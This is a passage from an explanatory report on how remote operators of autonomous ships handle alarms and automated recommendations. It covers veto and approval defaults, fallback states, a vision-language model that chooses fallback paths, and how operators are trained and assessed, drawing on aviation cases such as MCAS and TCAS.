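The remedy was to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches. This step was in the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but none of the alerts directed pilots to that checklist. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand and restored the power. MCAS acted without a countdown or an announcement, so the pilots had to infer from the aircraft's behaviour that there was an automatic action to reject.

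*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing expected pilots to react and how multiple alerts affect them. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between Boeing's assumptions and flights on which "pilots were faced with multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". According to the NTSB, official guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. A pilot who handles each fault well on its own in a simulator may do much worse when three signals arrive together and suggest different faults.

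The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) lists several of the seven recommendations that NTSB made to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. regulator. NTSB said Boeing should improve alerts, procedures or training where needed, so that pilots would be less likely to act differently from what Boeing had assumed and the consequences would be less serious if they did. It said the FAA should require similar reassessments for most other passenger aircraft and develop "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about pilots. NTSB also wanted design standards for diagnostic tools that would rank failure indications and make them clearer.

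In December 2020, Congress passed the U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting* section, which bars the FAA from certifying a new type of transport aircraft after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories, and helps the crew in "prioritizing corrective actions and responding to systems failures". This comes closer than the IMO's wording to requiring that the system recommend actions, because it covers the order of actions as well as the information behind them.

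An FAA notice describes the changes that the law requires on all 737 MAX aircraft. They include an additional, calculated value for the angle of attack and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalents. Both mainly address false alarms and should reduce the number of misleading signals, but neither directs the crew to a checklist.

Once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations, another provision of the U.S. Code will require manufacturers to show that they have used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. Under a similar rule for ships, a company would have to support the maximum response time in Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition with evidence from its own control room.

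### Earlier alarms and false ones

An earlier alarm gives the operator more time, but the system must predict further ahead, so its errors are larger. In an invented example, a ship will pass a mile away, and an alarm sounds whenever the predicted distance is below half a mile. If the prediction errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by 0.05 miles for each minute ahead, it is 0.3 miles at 6 minutes and 0.6 at 12. The alarm then sounds falsely for about 5 per cent of such ships at 6 minutes and 20 per cent at 12, so doubling the warning time quadruples the false alarms.

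Madsen and colleagues faced this choice in the fjord and settled on one to two minutes. A designer can partly avoid the choice by using two stages, as TCAS does. The early stage can be wrong fairly often if it requires only a glance from the operator, while the later one should sound only when the operator has to act. The bridge standard already has suitable priorities, since a caution is silent and clears when the condition does. An operator with six ships may miss a silent light, but is then no worse off than with the later alarm alone.

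Under the ship code, a system critical to the ship's operation should raise an alert when it exceeds, "or is about to exceed", the conditions it was designed for. This helps with foreseeable limits such as wind speed or the edge of a charted area. A system whose camera mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy will not raise such an alert, because it has not detected anything wrong.

### One recommendation or several

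A single recommendation is quick to read, but an operator who rejects it has to search for a manoeuvre from scratch. If the system offers several, the operator may find one that suits information the system lacks, such as a radio message, but has to spend time comparing them. Several options are more useful when they are different kinds of manoeuvre. Turns of 20, 25 and 30 degrees share most of their weaknesses, whereas a turn and a reduction in speed are less likely to fail for the same reason.

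The evidence does not settle how many options a display should show. AIM, the program that Weber and colleagues tested, showed navigators a main suggestion with alternatives, and some navigators mistook its emergency full turn for an ordinary option. NASA's drone pilots were faster with coloured bands that showed all the unsafe headings at once than with a tool that made them test one option at a time. This suggests that the form of the display matters at least as much as the number of options, though none of these experiments varied the number alone.

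An experiment by Christensen and colleagues also supports showing more than one option. At least 11 people looked at each of 40 harbour scenes and marked the movements they found acceptable. When choosing the best one, they often split between sensible answers, such as stopping near a person in the water and steering away, so the researchers allowed up to three "best" movements per scene. A system that shows only one of three equally good options will provoke some disagreements that have nothing to do with safety. If there is time for only one, the display could at least mark the other safe directions, so that an operator who dislikes the recommendation can see where else to go.

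### Showing what the system has detected

An operator can check a recommendation much faster if the screen marks the vessels and objects that the recommendation takes into account. These markers help the operator distinguish errors of analysis from errors of decision. If a fishing boat is visible on the camera but has no marker, the recommendation has probably left it out. If every vessel has a marker and the recommended turn still looks wrong, the operator can concentrate on the choice of manoeuvre.

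In a study by Christensen and colleagues, operators supervising a small vessel asked for markers of this kind. They found it hard to divide their attention between a camera view and a map. They wanted the camera view to show the vessel's path and label the hazard with its distance and bearing. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it. The study ran only five sessions, with a single type of hazard, so its results are useful for improving a display but can't establish that the improvements work.

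A written description is a poorer check than a marker. In the same research, AI models sometimes proposed a reasonable action, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without recognising the hazard. An operator who read only "slow down and keep clear" could easily have assumed that the system had seen the diver's flag.

Markers can cover the camera picture in a busy harbour, and a missing marker is harder to notice than a wrong one. The operator also has to search the picture without relying on the markers, because someone who looks only at marked objects will miss whatever the system missed.

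### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Automation transparency means showing an operator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experimental studies, selected from 1,714 search results, that compared different amounts of this information. Nine were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops. The rest came from driving, civil defence, aviation, nuclear power and robotics, and none came from shipping.

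Eight of the studies used a three-level scheme. In one, researchers designed a display for an autonomous squad member, a robot that follows a squad. The first level showed the robot's current resources, the second showed its priorities, and the third showed how its resources would change and how uncertain the forecast was. For a ship, the three levels would show its planned turn, the rule and vessels that prompted the turn, and the predicted passing distances with their margins of error.

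The review found that performance generally tended to improve with more transparency. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve without added workload, both when people responded to the automation's proposals and when they supervised it. The workload result matters because more information takes longer to read, and an earlier review had found signs of added workload, based on pupil size in one study.

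These findings support showing reasons, but they do not settle how much to show. The effects varied with the task, the kind of automation and how well the designers had built the information into the main display. The positive conclusion also does not extend to people who only monitor, as an operator ashore does for most of a watch. On ships, there is reason for caution because Madsen and colleagues saw a tendency towards passive decisions when they added such information. An operator who is given a convincing explanation can also become less inclined to look for information it omits.

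Showing uncertainty could be especially helpful in disagreements, because the operator can then give the advice less weight where the system is weak. But the confidence figure has to be accurate. If a system reports 90 per cent confidence but is right in only 70 per cent of such cases, the figure would do harm, because an operator who trusted it would give the advice too much weight.

Even an accurate warning is of limited use to an operator who has no better information than the system. The system that Kondratyev and colleagues tested gave the operator more authority as the position estimate became less certain. This makes sense if the operator can see the berth through a window. An operator ashore may depend on the same degraded sensors, and would then have to handle the most difficult encounters with the worst information.

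### Porathe's display for getting into the loop

Porathe's warning screen, in the encounter with the ship on the port bow, combines several of these ideas. The screen, which Porathe calls a display for "quickly getting into the loop", is for an operator who was thinking about another vessel when the chime sounded. Each part shortens one step of the takeover. The border and icon direct the operator to the hazard, the analysis and weather help the operator judge it, and the recommendation provides a manoeuvre so the operator doesn't have to search for one.

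On a compact screen like this, the icon, the analysis and the recommendation may all come from the same software. If it has misidentified the other ship, all three will be consistent but wrong. A live camera picture beside them would give the operator an independent way to check them.

Porathe presents the display as a concept and reports no test with operators. The fjord experiment tested some of the same ideas, but it used a different display and did not compare it with a bare alarm. The harbour sessions by Christensen and colleagues suggest some changes, because operators preferred short phrases to dense text and, under time pressure, needed a permanent, explicit sign of who was steering.

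### Waiting for approval or acting unless vetoed

A system that waits for approval and one that acts unless vetoed can show the operator the same recommendation at the same moment, but if no answer reaches the ship, only the second will carry it out.

| What happens | System that waits for approval | System that acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator agrees | The turn starts on approval | The turn starts when the countdown ends, or earlier if the operator can confirm it |
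| The operator disagrees | The turn does not start, but the hazard remains | The operator must veto in time, and the hazard remains |
| The operator says nothing | The ship carries on, or falls back on a holding action | The ship turns, whether or not the turn is right |
| The link fails before the recommendation arrives | The same as silence | The ship makes a turn that nobody ashore has seen |
| The link fails before the operator's answer arrives | The ship never receives the approval | The ship never receives the veto, and makes the turn the operator rejected |

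TCAS normally relies on the pilot to fly the manoeuvre, so an aircraft in level flight stays at the same height if the pilot does nothing. In the European radar data, most such aircraft showed no response to a command to climb or descend, for whatever reason. MCAS was at the other extreme. It acted without the pilots' approval and could resume a few seconds after they countered it, so countering it was hardly a veto.

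Which default is safer depends on what the ship would otherwise do. By the break-even formula, acting on a recommendation when the operator doesn't respond is worthwhile if the recommendation is right often enough to beat the alternative. In an invented example, a ship that holds its course passes too close in 40 of every 100 encounters, while a correct turn reduces this to 5 and a wrong one raises it to 70. Turning is then safer if the recommendation is right more than 46 per cent of the time. If the ship can instead slow down safely and pass too close in only 10 of every 100 encounters, the recommendation has to be right more than 92 per cent of the time. Acting by default can therefore be safer on one ship and waiting safer on another, even if both use the same software.

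Operators may also behave differently under the two defaults. An operator who must approve each action has to respond, but after approving fifty good turns may stop reading them. An operator with a veto can ignore good recommendations and has less practice when a bad one appears. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students whose aid acted without asking were slower to repair what it had missed. That aid had no countdown, so the result supports approval over veto only indirectly.

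The ship code uses both defaults. The navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The code does not require approval for actions to avoid a collision, but the operator must be able to override them. Whether such an action counts as a change to the plan depends on limits of allowable deviation, which someone has to set in advance. A large avoidance turn in narrow waters could exceed those limits.

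A countdown with a button for immediate approval would let the operator start a good turn early, which several navigators in the fjord could do only by taking the controls. If the operator didn't respond, the recommendation would still take effect in time to help. The countdown would still have to be long enough for the operator to understand the traffic.

A ship needs a separate default for when it loses its link to the operator. It can't detect whether a silent operator is thinking or cut off unless the ship and centre exchange regular signals. If the signals stop, the operator can no longer veto an action, so the ship can take a more cautious one than it would have proposed to an attentive operator. Under the code, the ship and centre should monitor the connection, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. But the ship may still have to turn to avoid a vessel on a collision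 course, because the COLREGs apply with or without a link.

### A holding action that buys time

The fallback state in the code is a condition planned in advance for when the ship can no longer operate within its limits. A single faulty system need not trigger it if the ship as a whole can still operate safely. When the ship enters a fallback state, it should notify the operator and avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes. A separate alert is needed if the ship cannot enter a fallback state, and a contingency plan applies if the fallback fails.

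Slowing down is a natural choice, but it gives more time with some hazards than with others. A ship at 10 knots that slows to 5 has twice as long before it reaches a fixed obstacle. If the hazard is another ship approaching from ahead at 10 knots, the combined speed falls only from 20 to 15 knots, so the time to collision increases by a third. Both figures ignore the time it takes to slow down.

Large ships also stop slowly. The IMO's manoeuvring standards allow most ships up to 15 ship lengths to stop from full speed, which is 3 kilometres for a 200-metre ship. A stand-on vessel that slows without warning may also spoil the manoeuvre that would have resolved the encounter.

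Even for a small vessel in a harbour, holding position is often the wrong action. Christensen and colleagues had people rate 40 scenes, and holding position was among the acceptable actions in only 45 per cent of them. They had chosen scenes with unusual hazards, so the figure would probably be higher for everyday alerts. The same problem arose in the two-boat encounter in the Trondheim simulator, where stopping for one boat left the ferry in the path of the next.

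The code therefore allows for more than one fallback state, and may require several independent ones, depending on the risk assessment. A ship could hold position in a sheltered basin, slow down in open water or, in a narrow channel, continue to a safe anchorage. When the alarm sounds, a person or the automation has to choose among these states.

### A vision-language model chooses the fallback

Christensen and colleagues used vision-language models to make this choice. Ordinary avoidance software cannot easily make it when the safe movement depends on what an object means, as with a diver's flag or a burning boat.

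Their method restricts what the model can do. When an alert sounds, a separate program identifies the water in one camera picture. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and removes any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything that isn't water. Up to 15 numbered paths remain, and number zero means holding position. The model receives the picture with the paths drawn on it and returns one number, with a few words describing the scene, what it implies and what to do. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model returns no valid answer or has no paths to choose from, the vessel holds position.

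A 40-pixel margin represents a shorter distance near the vessel than further away, so it gives the least protection at close range, where protection matters most. For a working system, Christensen and colleagues recommend radar, laser ranging or other sensors that measure distance.

In the first test, the models described the hazard in 40 harbour scenes, ten each of a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. Another AI model compared the descriptions with human ones and scored them from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.87 when it reasoned for about a minute and 0.83 when it reasoned minimally and took 7 seconds. The older GPT-4.1 also scored 0.83, in under 6 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 was faster than both but scored only 0.51.

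Answer quality varied widely between hazards, which the average does not show. The worst quarter of all answers contained 64 per cent of the answers about diver's flags but only 1 per cent of those about fires. The fires and signs were added artificially to real photographs, which may have made them easier to recognise. The flags and people were real, small and easy to confuse with buoys.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. The second test compared the models' choices, made by majority vote over three attempts, with those of the human raters. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of the raters had marked it. For comparison, the researchers applied five simple rules that ignored what the objects meant. The table shows two of these rules.

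| Who or what chose | Response time | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 16.1 s | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.7 s | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 s | 55% | 43% |
| Always hold position | None | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | None | 50% | 13% |

The best model did better than all five rules, but the raters did not accept its choice in 13 of the 40 scenes. With so few scenes, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 52 to 80 per cent, which overlaps with the range for always holding position (31 to 60 per cent). The faster models had a smaller advantage. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be quicker and more accurate, so the figures are a better guide to where the difficulty lies than to what a system built now could achieve.

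For the ten fire scenes, the researchers calculated how much the vessel's distance from the flames would change in a minute. The paths GPT-5 chose increased it by an average of 3.5 metres, whereas continuing on course would have reduced it by 4.3. In the best scene the vessel gained almost 20 metres, and in the worst it ended up about a metre closer. The average benefit over staying put was therefore small and came mainly from some of the scenes.

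Finally, the researchers ran the whole sequence five times on a real vessel near a diver's flag. They raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond because they had chosen a slower one that recognised the flag well. In one run, the model's output was a path down the middle of the channel, with the reason that divers might be in the water. The operators then took the joystick and brought the vessel to the dock. The trial showed that the parts work together on the water, but it did not test whether the system would have detected the flag in time.

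The operator's authority over the vessel also increases in stages. If α rises from 0 to 1 during the switch to manual control, the force on the vessel is

(1 − α) × the automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × the operator's command.

When the operator first touches the joystick, α is 0, so the automation's commands still have their full effect and the operator's have half of theirs. If the two push equally hard in opposite directions, the vessel keeps moving in the automation's direction until α passes one third. This gradual transition makes the takeover smoother and lets the automation resume if the link fails partway through. But an operator who takes the joystick because the chosen path is dangerous needs full control at once, so the time budget should include the length of the transition.

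## Training and testing the people who take over

When an alarm gives no remedy, the operator needs to diagnose the problem and manoeuvre quickly, whereas an operator who disagrees with the software needs to know where it tends to go wrong and when not to intervene. Most research on training concerns the second skill.

### Practising with automation that fails

Letting a system fail in training is one way to teach people that it can be wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students in Berlin, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed steps for dealing with it. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but they had to click the mouse to see each reading, and it disappeared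 after ten seconds.

All the students learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned them that the aid could fail. During practice, one group also saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the other saw it handle all ten correctly. In the test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| What the student did wrong in the test | Warned only | Warned, and practised with missed faults |
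|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Acted on the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The practice clearly helped with the first missed fault, even though the percentages probably represent only eight of ten students and two of eleven. The groups did equally well on the second, presumably because the students who had only been warned had by then experienced a miss themselves. If one failure is enough to prepare people, it is better for them to experience it in a simulator than on a working ship.

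The practice did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Students who had experienced misses looked at more readings when the aid reported nothing, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others did. In earlier work by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. An operator who has practised spotting vessels that the sensors miss may therefore be no better prepared when the system recommends a bad turn.

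Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 with it (5 per cent). The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect of an early failure would last through months of reliable automation.

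The share of students who follow wrong advice varies greatly between these experiments, even among those who had no practice with failures. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report 21 per cent for a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, far below the 74 per cent in the table. The students in the 88-person experiment had to pass a test of manual fault-finding before taking part, which may be why they checked over 90 per cent of the relevant readings. Those in the 23-person experiment checked about 60 per cent.

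Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the larger experiment, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An instructor who recorded only which displays they opened would have graded all five as careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students followed the wrong advice even though they had already experienced a failure. But the results also show that practice can make the error much rarer, at least for a few hours and for the kind of failure practised.

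### Rehearsing collision advisories

Pilots can practise responding to TCAS advisories in a simulator, including advisories that conflict with a controller's instructions. The training program in Fleming and Pritchett (2013), *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS*, combined demonstrations with practice in realistic traffic. According to *Training pilots for collision avoidance*, the simulator linked a cockpit to air traffic control so that pilots could experience the kind of conflict the Tupolev crew faced over Lake Constance. Trained pilots complied with TCAS more often when a controller contradicted it.

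The comparison group came from a separate experiment, so differences between the pilots may explain part of the gain. The test also resembled the training, so the result is evidence that people can learn to handle a conflict they have rehearsed, but little evidence of how they would handle other conflicts. Pritchett and Fleming also list changes to the traffic display as a possible remedy for low compliance, but report that these had no significant effect, whereas training did.

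Training that only urges pilots to respond promptly could make them respond too strongly. IFALPA's *TCAS pilot training issues*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, describes a crew that pitched their aircraft from 4.4 degrees nose up to 17.8 degrees nose down in seven seconds. When the pilot pulled out of the descent, the forces injured 21 people, four seriously. A ship's operator who throws the rudder hard over after every alarm would have learned a similar bad habit.

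UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from the British aviation regulator, divides the objectives of pilot training into academic training, manoeuvre training, initial evaluation and recurrent qualification. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US airlines are also expected to teach how TCAS, a type of ACAS, can fail when other systems on the aircraft stop supplying data. A remote operation centre for ships could copy this structure, but its exercises would need to include more recommendations that the operator should refuse, because ships' systems do not coordinate their manoeuvres as TCAS does.

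### Explaining how the system works

An operator who understands a system should find it easier to predict its mistakes. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) say operators need a sound mental model of how a system's parts affect one another to direct their attention to the right information. In *What Do We Tell Drivers*, Casner (2019) draws on experience with pilots to make a similar case for drivers of partly automated cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the potential remedies for automation bias.

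These arguments are reasonable but are weaker evidence than a trial. The Berlin experiments also suggest that a general warning achieves little, since most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first missed fault. A specific explanation might do better than a warning that the software can be wrong, which applies to every encounter. For example, a navigator using AIM who knows that the software assumes other ships will hold their course has a reason to be suspicious when a third vessel is about to force one of those ships to turn.

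### What fades when people rarely steer

An operator who supervises ships for months without steering one will lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1971 study in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls held up well, but they became significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

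Casner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 16 airline pilots who flew regularly but relied on automation. In a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots handled the aircraft fairly well without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer. During the arrival, they left their assigned course in one of 48 cases, though they missed the assigned speed in seven and the altitude in five.

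They had more trouble when the researchers took away the computer that manages the route. None of the 16 still practised navigating by radio beacons, although all had trained in it. Fifteen found their way to the beacon, but four then failed to set the final approach course, three descended too low and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots mostly remembered how to operate the equipment but lacked the habit of working out where they were and what came next.

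The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the alerts for them. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Diagnosed it | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed from the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 9 | 6 strayed from the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning, and 8 of them did so four times or more |

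Interpreting puzzling indications resembles the work that follows an alarm without a remedy, where noticing the problem is easier than diagnosing it. Pilots who said that they at least sometimes practised with such indications in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice covers only a few familiar failures. The Air France co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings, but not at the altitude where they encountered them. Exercises for ship operators should therefore vary the fault, the traffic and the timing of the alarm, so that operators practise diagnosis instead of memorising an answer.

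Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation's work closely may help preserve navigation skill, but the study had 16 pilots and no training trial, so it is equally possible that the attentive pilots were better navigators to begin with.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared pilots with very different amounts of recent practice. The airline's schedulers assigned 57 pilots to the experiment, which avoided a bias toward confident pilots, who volunteer more readily. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6. After an equipment failure disabled the autopilot, each pilot had to fly the approach by hand.

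Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) strayed outside the limits that apply in a licence test. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so that difference by itself could be due to chance. But the captains' typical deviations from the approach path were more than twice as large, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. The captains were about 20 years older and flew a heavier type of aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from lack of practice. They also had over four times as many flight hours, which shows that a long career does not guarantee current skill.

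The captains and first officers each had four simulator sessions a year. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. Simulator time may therefore do little for skills that the sessions leave out. Haslbeck and colleagues also cite a study by Ebbatson in which manual flying in the preceding weeks mattered more than total career hours.

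How often remote operators need refresher training is still a matter of judgement. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues note that researchers know little about which refreshers slow the loss of skill in highly automated work. Based on the pilots' results, short, frequent exercises in reading traffic and choosing a manoeuvre look like a better use of time than joystick practice, because people seem to lose joystick skills more slowly.

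### Mariners or a new profession

Employers disagree about whether these skills belong to seafaring or to a separate occupation. OMS Group hires certified master mariners to pilot its uncrewed survey vessels. In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026), who work for the technology company ABB, heard both views from 44 maritime professionals. Most of the professionals worked in Nordic ferry services.

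The case for sea experience is that it teaches judgement that is hard to write down. Engineers in the study said they noticed faults by an odd sound or smell before any alarm went off. Navigators said that interpreting ambiguous traffic takes seamanship, which avoidance software lacks. A former officer working ashore cannot smell burning insulation, but is more likely than someone without sea experience to know what information is missing and what to ask for. The tests of AIM give this argument some support, because navigators objected to its advice for reasons of seamanship that the program could not take into account.

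Other participants described remote operation as a different job. It requires knowing electrical and digital systems, diagnosing problems from a distance, and dividing attention among several ships. Operators may mistakenly attribute something about one ship to another, which is called the carryover effect, and years on a single bridge give little practice in avoiding this. Operators also need to know the particular system. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors, and nobody could have learned this on an older ship.

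These interviews record what experienced people expect, so they cannot show who performs better. The simulator evidence is limited. Navigators and gamers took over the small ferry about equally fast, but the task hardly required the COLREGs. Among the masters Wróbel and colleagues surveyed, length of service had practically no correlation with estimated response time.

The two sides are partly talking about different steps of the takeover. Sea experience should help most in judging the risk and choosing a manoeuvre, while specialist training should help most in finding the right ship, understanding the software and switching control. A useful experiment would train people from outside shipping in both sets of skills for several months, then compare them with mariners in encounters where the COLREGs matter. Until there are results from such a test, hiring mariners and training them in remote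 systems looks like the safer choice for open waters. That policy may not last, because a fleet with fewer crews will produce fewer people with sea experience.

### What the rules require in 2026

The IMO's code for autonomous ships is still voluntary, so it does not by itself require remote operators to hold a certificate. The STCW Convention, the international agreement on seafarers' training and certificates, was written for people serving on board. National authorities can set their own conditions, so one country may reject a qualification that another accepts.

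Classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, have gone further. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes two documents from the Norwegian-based society DNV. The standard DNV-ST-0324 sets out the competences that remote operators need in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo, and DNV-RP-0323 recommends how to run a certification scheme for these operators. A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency has also produced a catalogue of skills that builds on the STCW standards for seafarers and serves as the foundation for a basic and an advanced course.

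The experts Man and Persson interviewed still called the lack of specific training standards and certification paths a major barrier. DNV's documents seem to contradict this, but the experts may have meant that no regulator requires or recognises a common qualification. A list of competences also does not specify how to test whether an operator can handle a bad recommendation.

### An example assessment

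A short assessment could present 24 encounters over about two hours, while the operator also looks after other ships.

| Encounter | Number | Right response | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare alarm, and the ship must act | 6 | A safe manoeuvre in time | Missed intervention |
| Bare alarm, and the ship should hold its course | 2 | Keep watching | Needless intervention |
| Right recommendation | 12 | Let it run | Needless intervention |
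| Wrong recommendation | 4 | Replace it with a safe manoeuvre in time | Missed intervention |

Ten encounters call for an intervention and 14 do not. Experts should agree beforehand on whether each encounter calls for one, and they should accept any safe manoeuvre, not only the one they prefer. Starting a recommended turn early should not count as a needless intervention. The first wrong recommendation should come after several right ones, as it would in service.

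Suppose the examiners used only the ten encounters that call for action. The table compares three invented operators, all of whom manoeuvre safely whenever they intervene.

| Operator | Missed, out of 10 | Needless, out of 14 | Score if the test contained only the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes every time | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| Never intervenes | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Judges each encounter | 2 | 2 | 80% |

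If a test doesn't penalise needless interventions, an operator who takes the controls at every alarm would get full marks and outscore one who exercises judgement. Training people for such a test would teach them to distrust every recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by using a definition that requires people to distinguish right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

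*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) illustrates why both errors matter, accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public, but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. A test that used only incorrect advice would have shown the cadets' advantage but missed the second result.

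Examiners should score time separately from correctness, so that a fast wrong decision does not make up for a slow right one. They should measure the time from when the hazard appears to the order that starts a safe manoeuvre, not just to the switch to manual control. They can then subtract this from the time at which the order would have come too late, and report the margin separately for alarms that offer no remedy and for wrong recommendations. A negative margin counts as a missed intervention.

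The test controls should take as much effort to use as the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Examiners should also pause some encounters to ask the operator what the ship is about to do and why they agree or disagree. Reichenbach and colleagues used questions like these to find the students who had looked at the evidence without absorbing it. The questions would also reveal when an operator rejects a bad plan because of a misunderstanding.

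Four wrong recommendations are too few to set a pass mark on. An operator who catches half of them in the long run would catch at least three out of four in 31 per cent of tests. Three sessions with different encounters would provide 12 wrong recommendations. With a pass mark of 10, the same operator would pass 2 per cent of the time, while one who catches 95 per cent of wrong recommendations would pass 98 per cent of the time.
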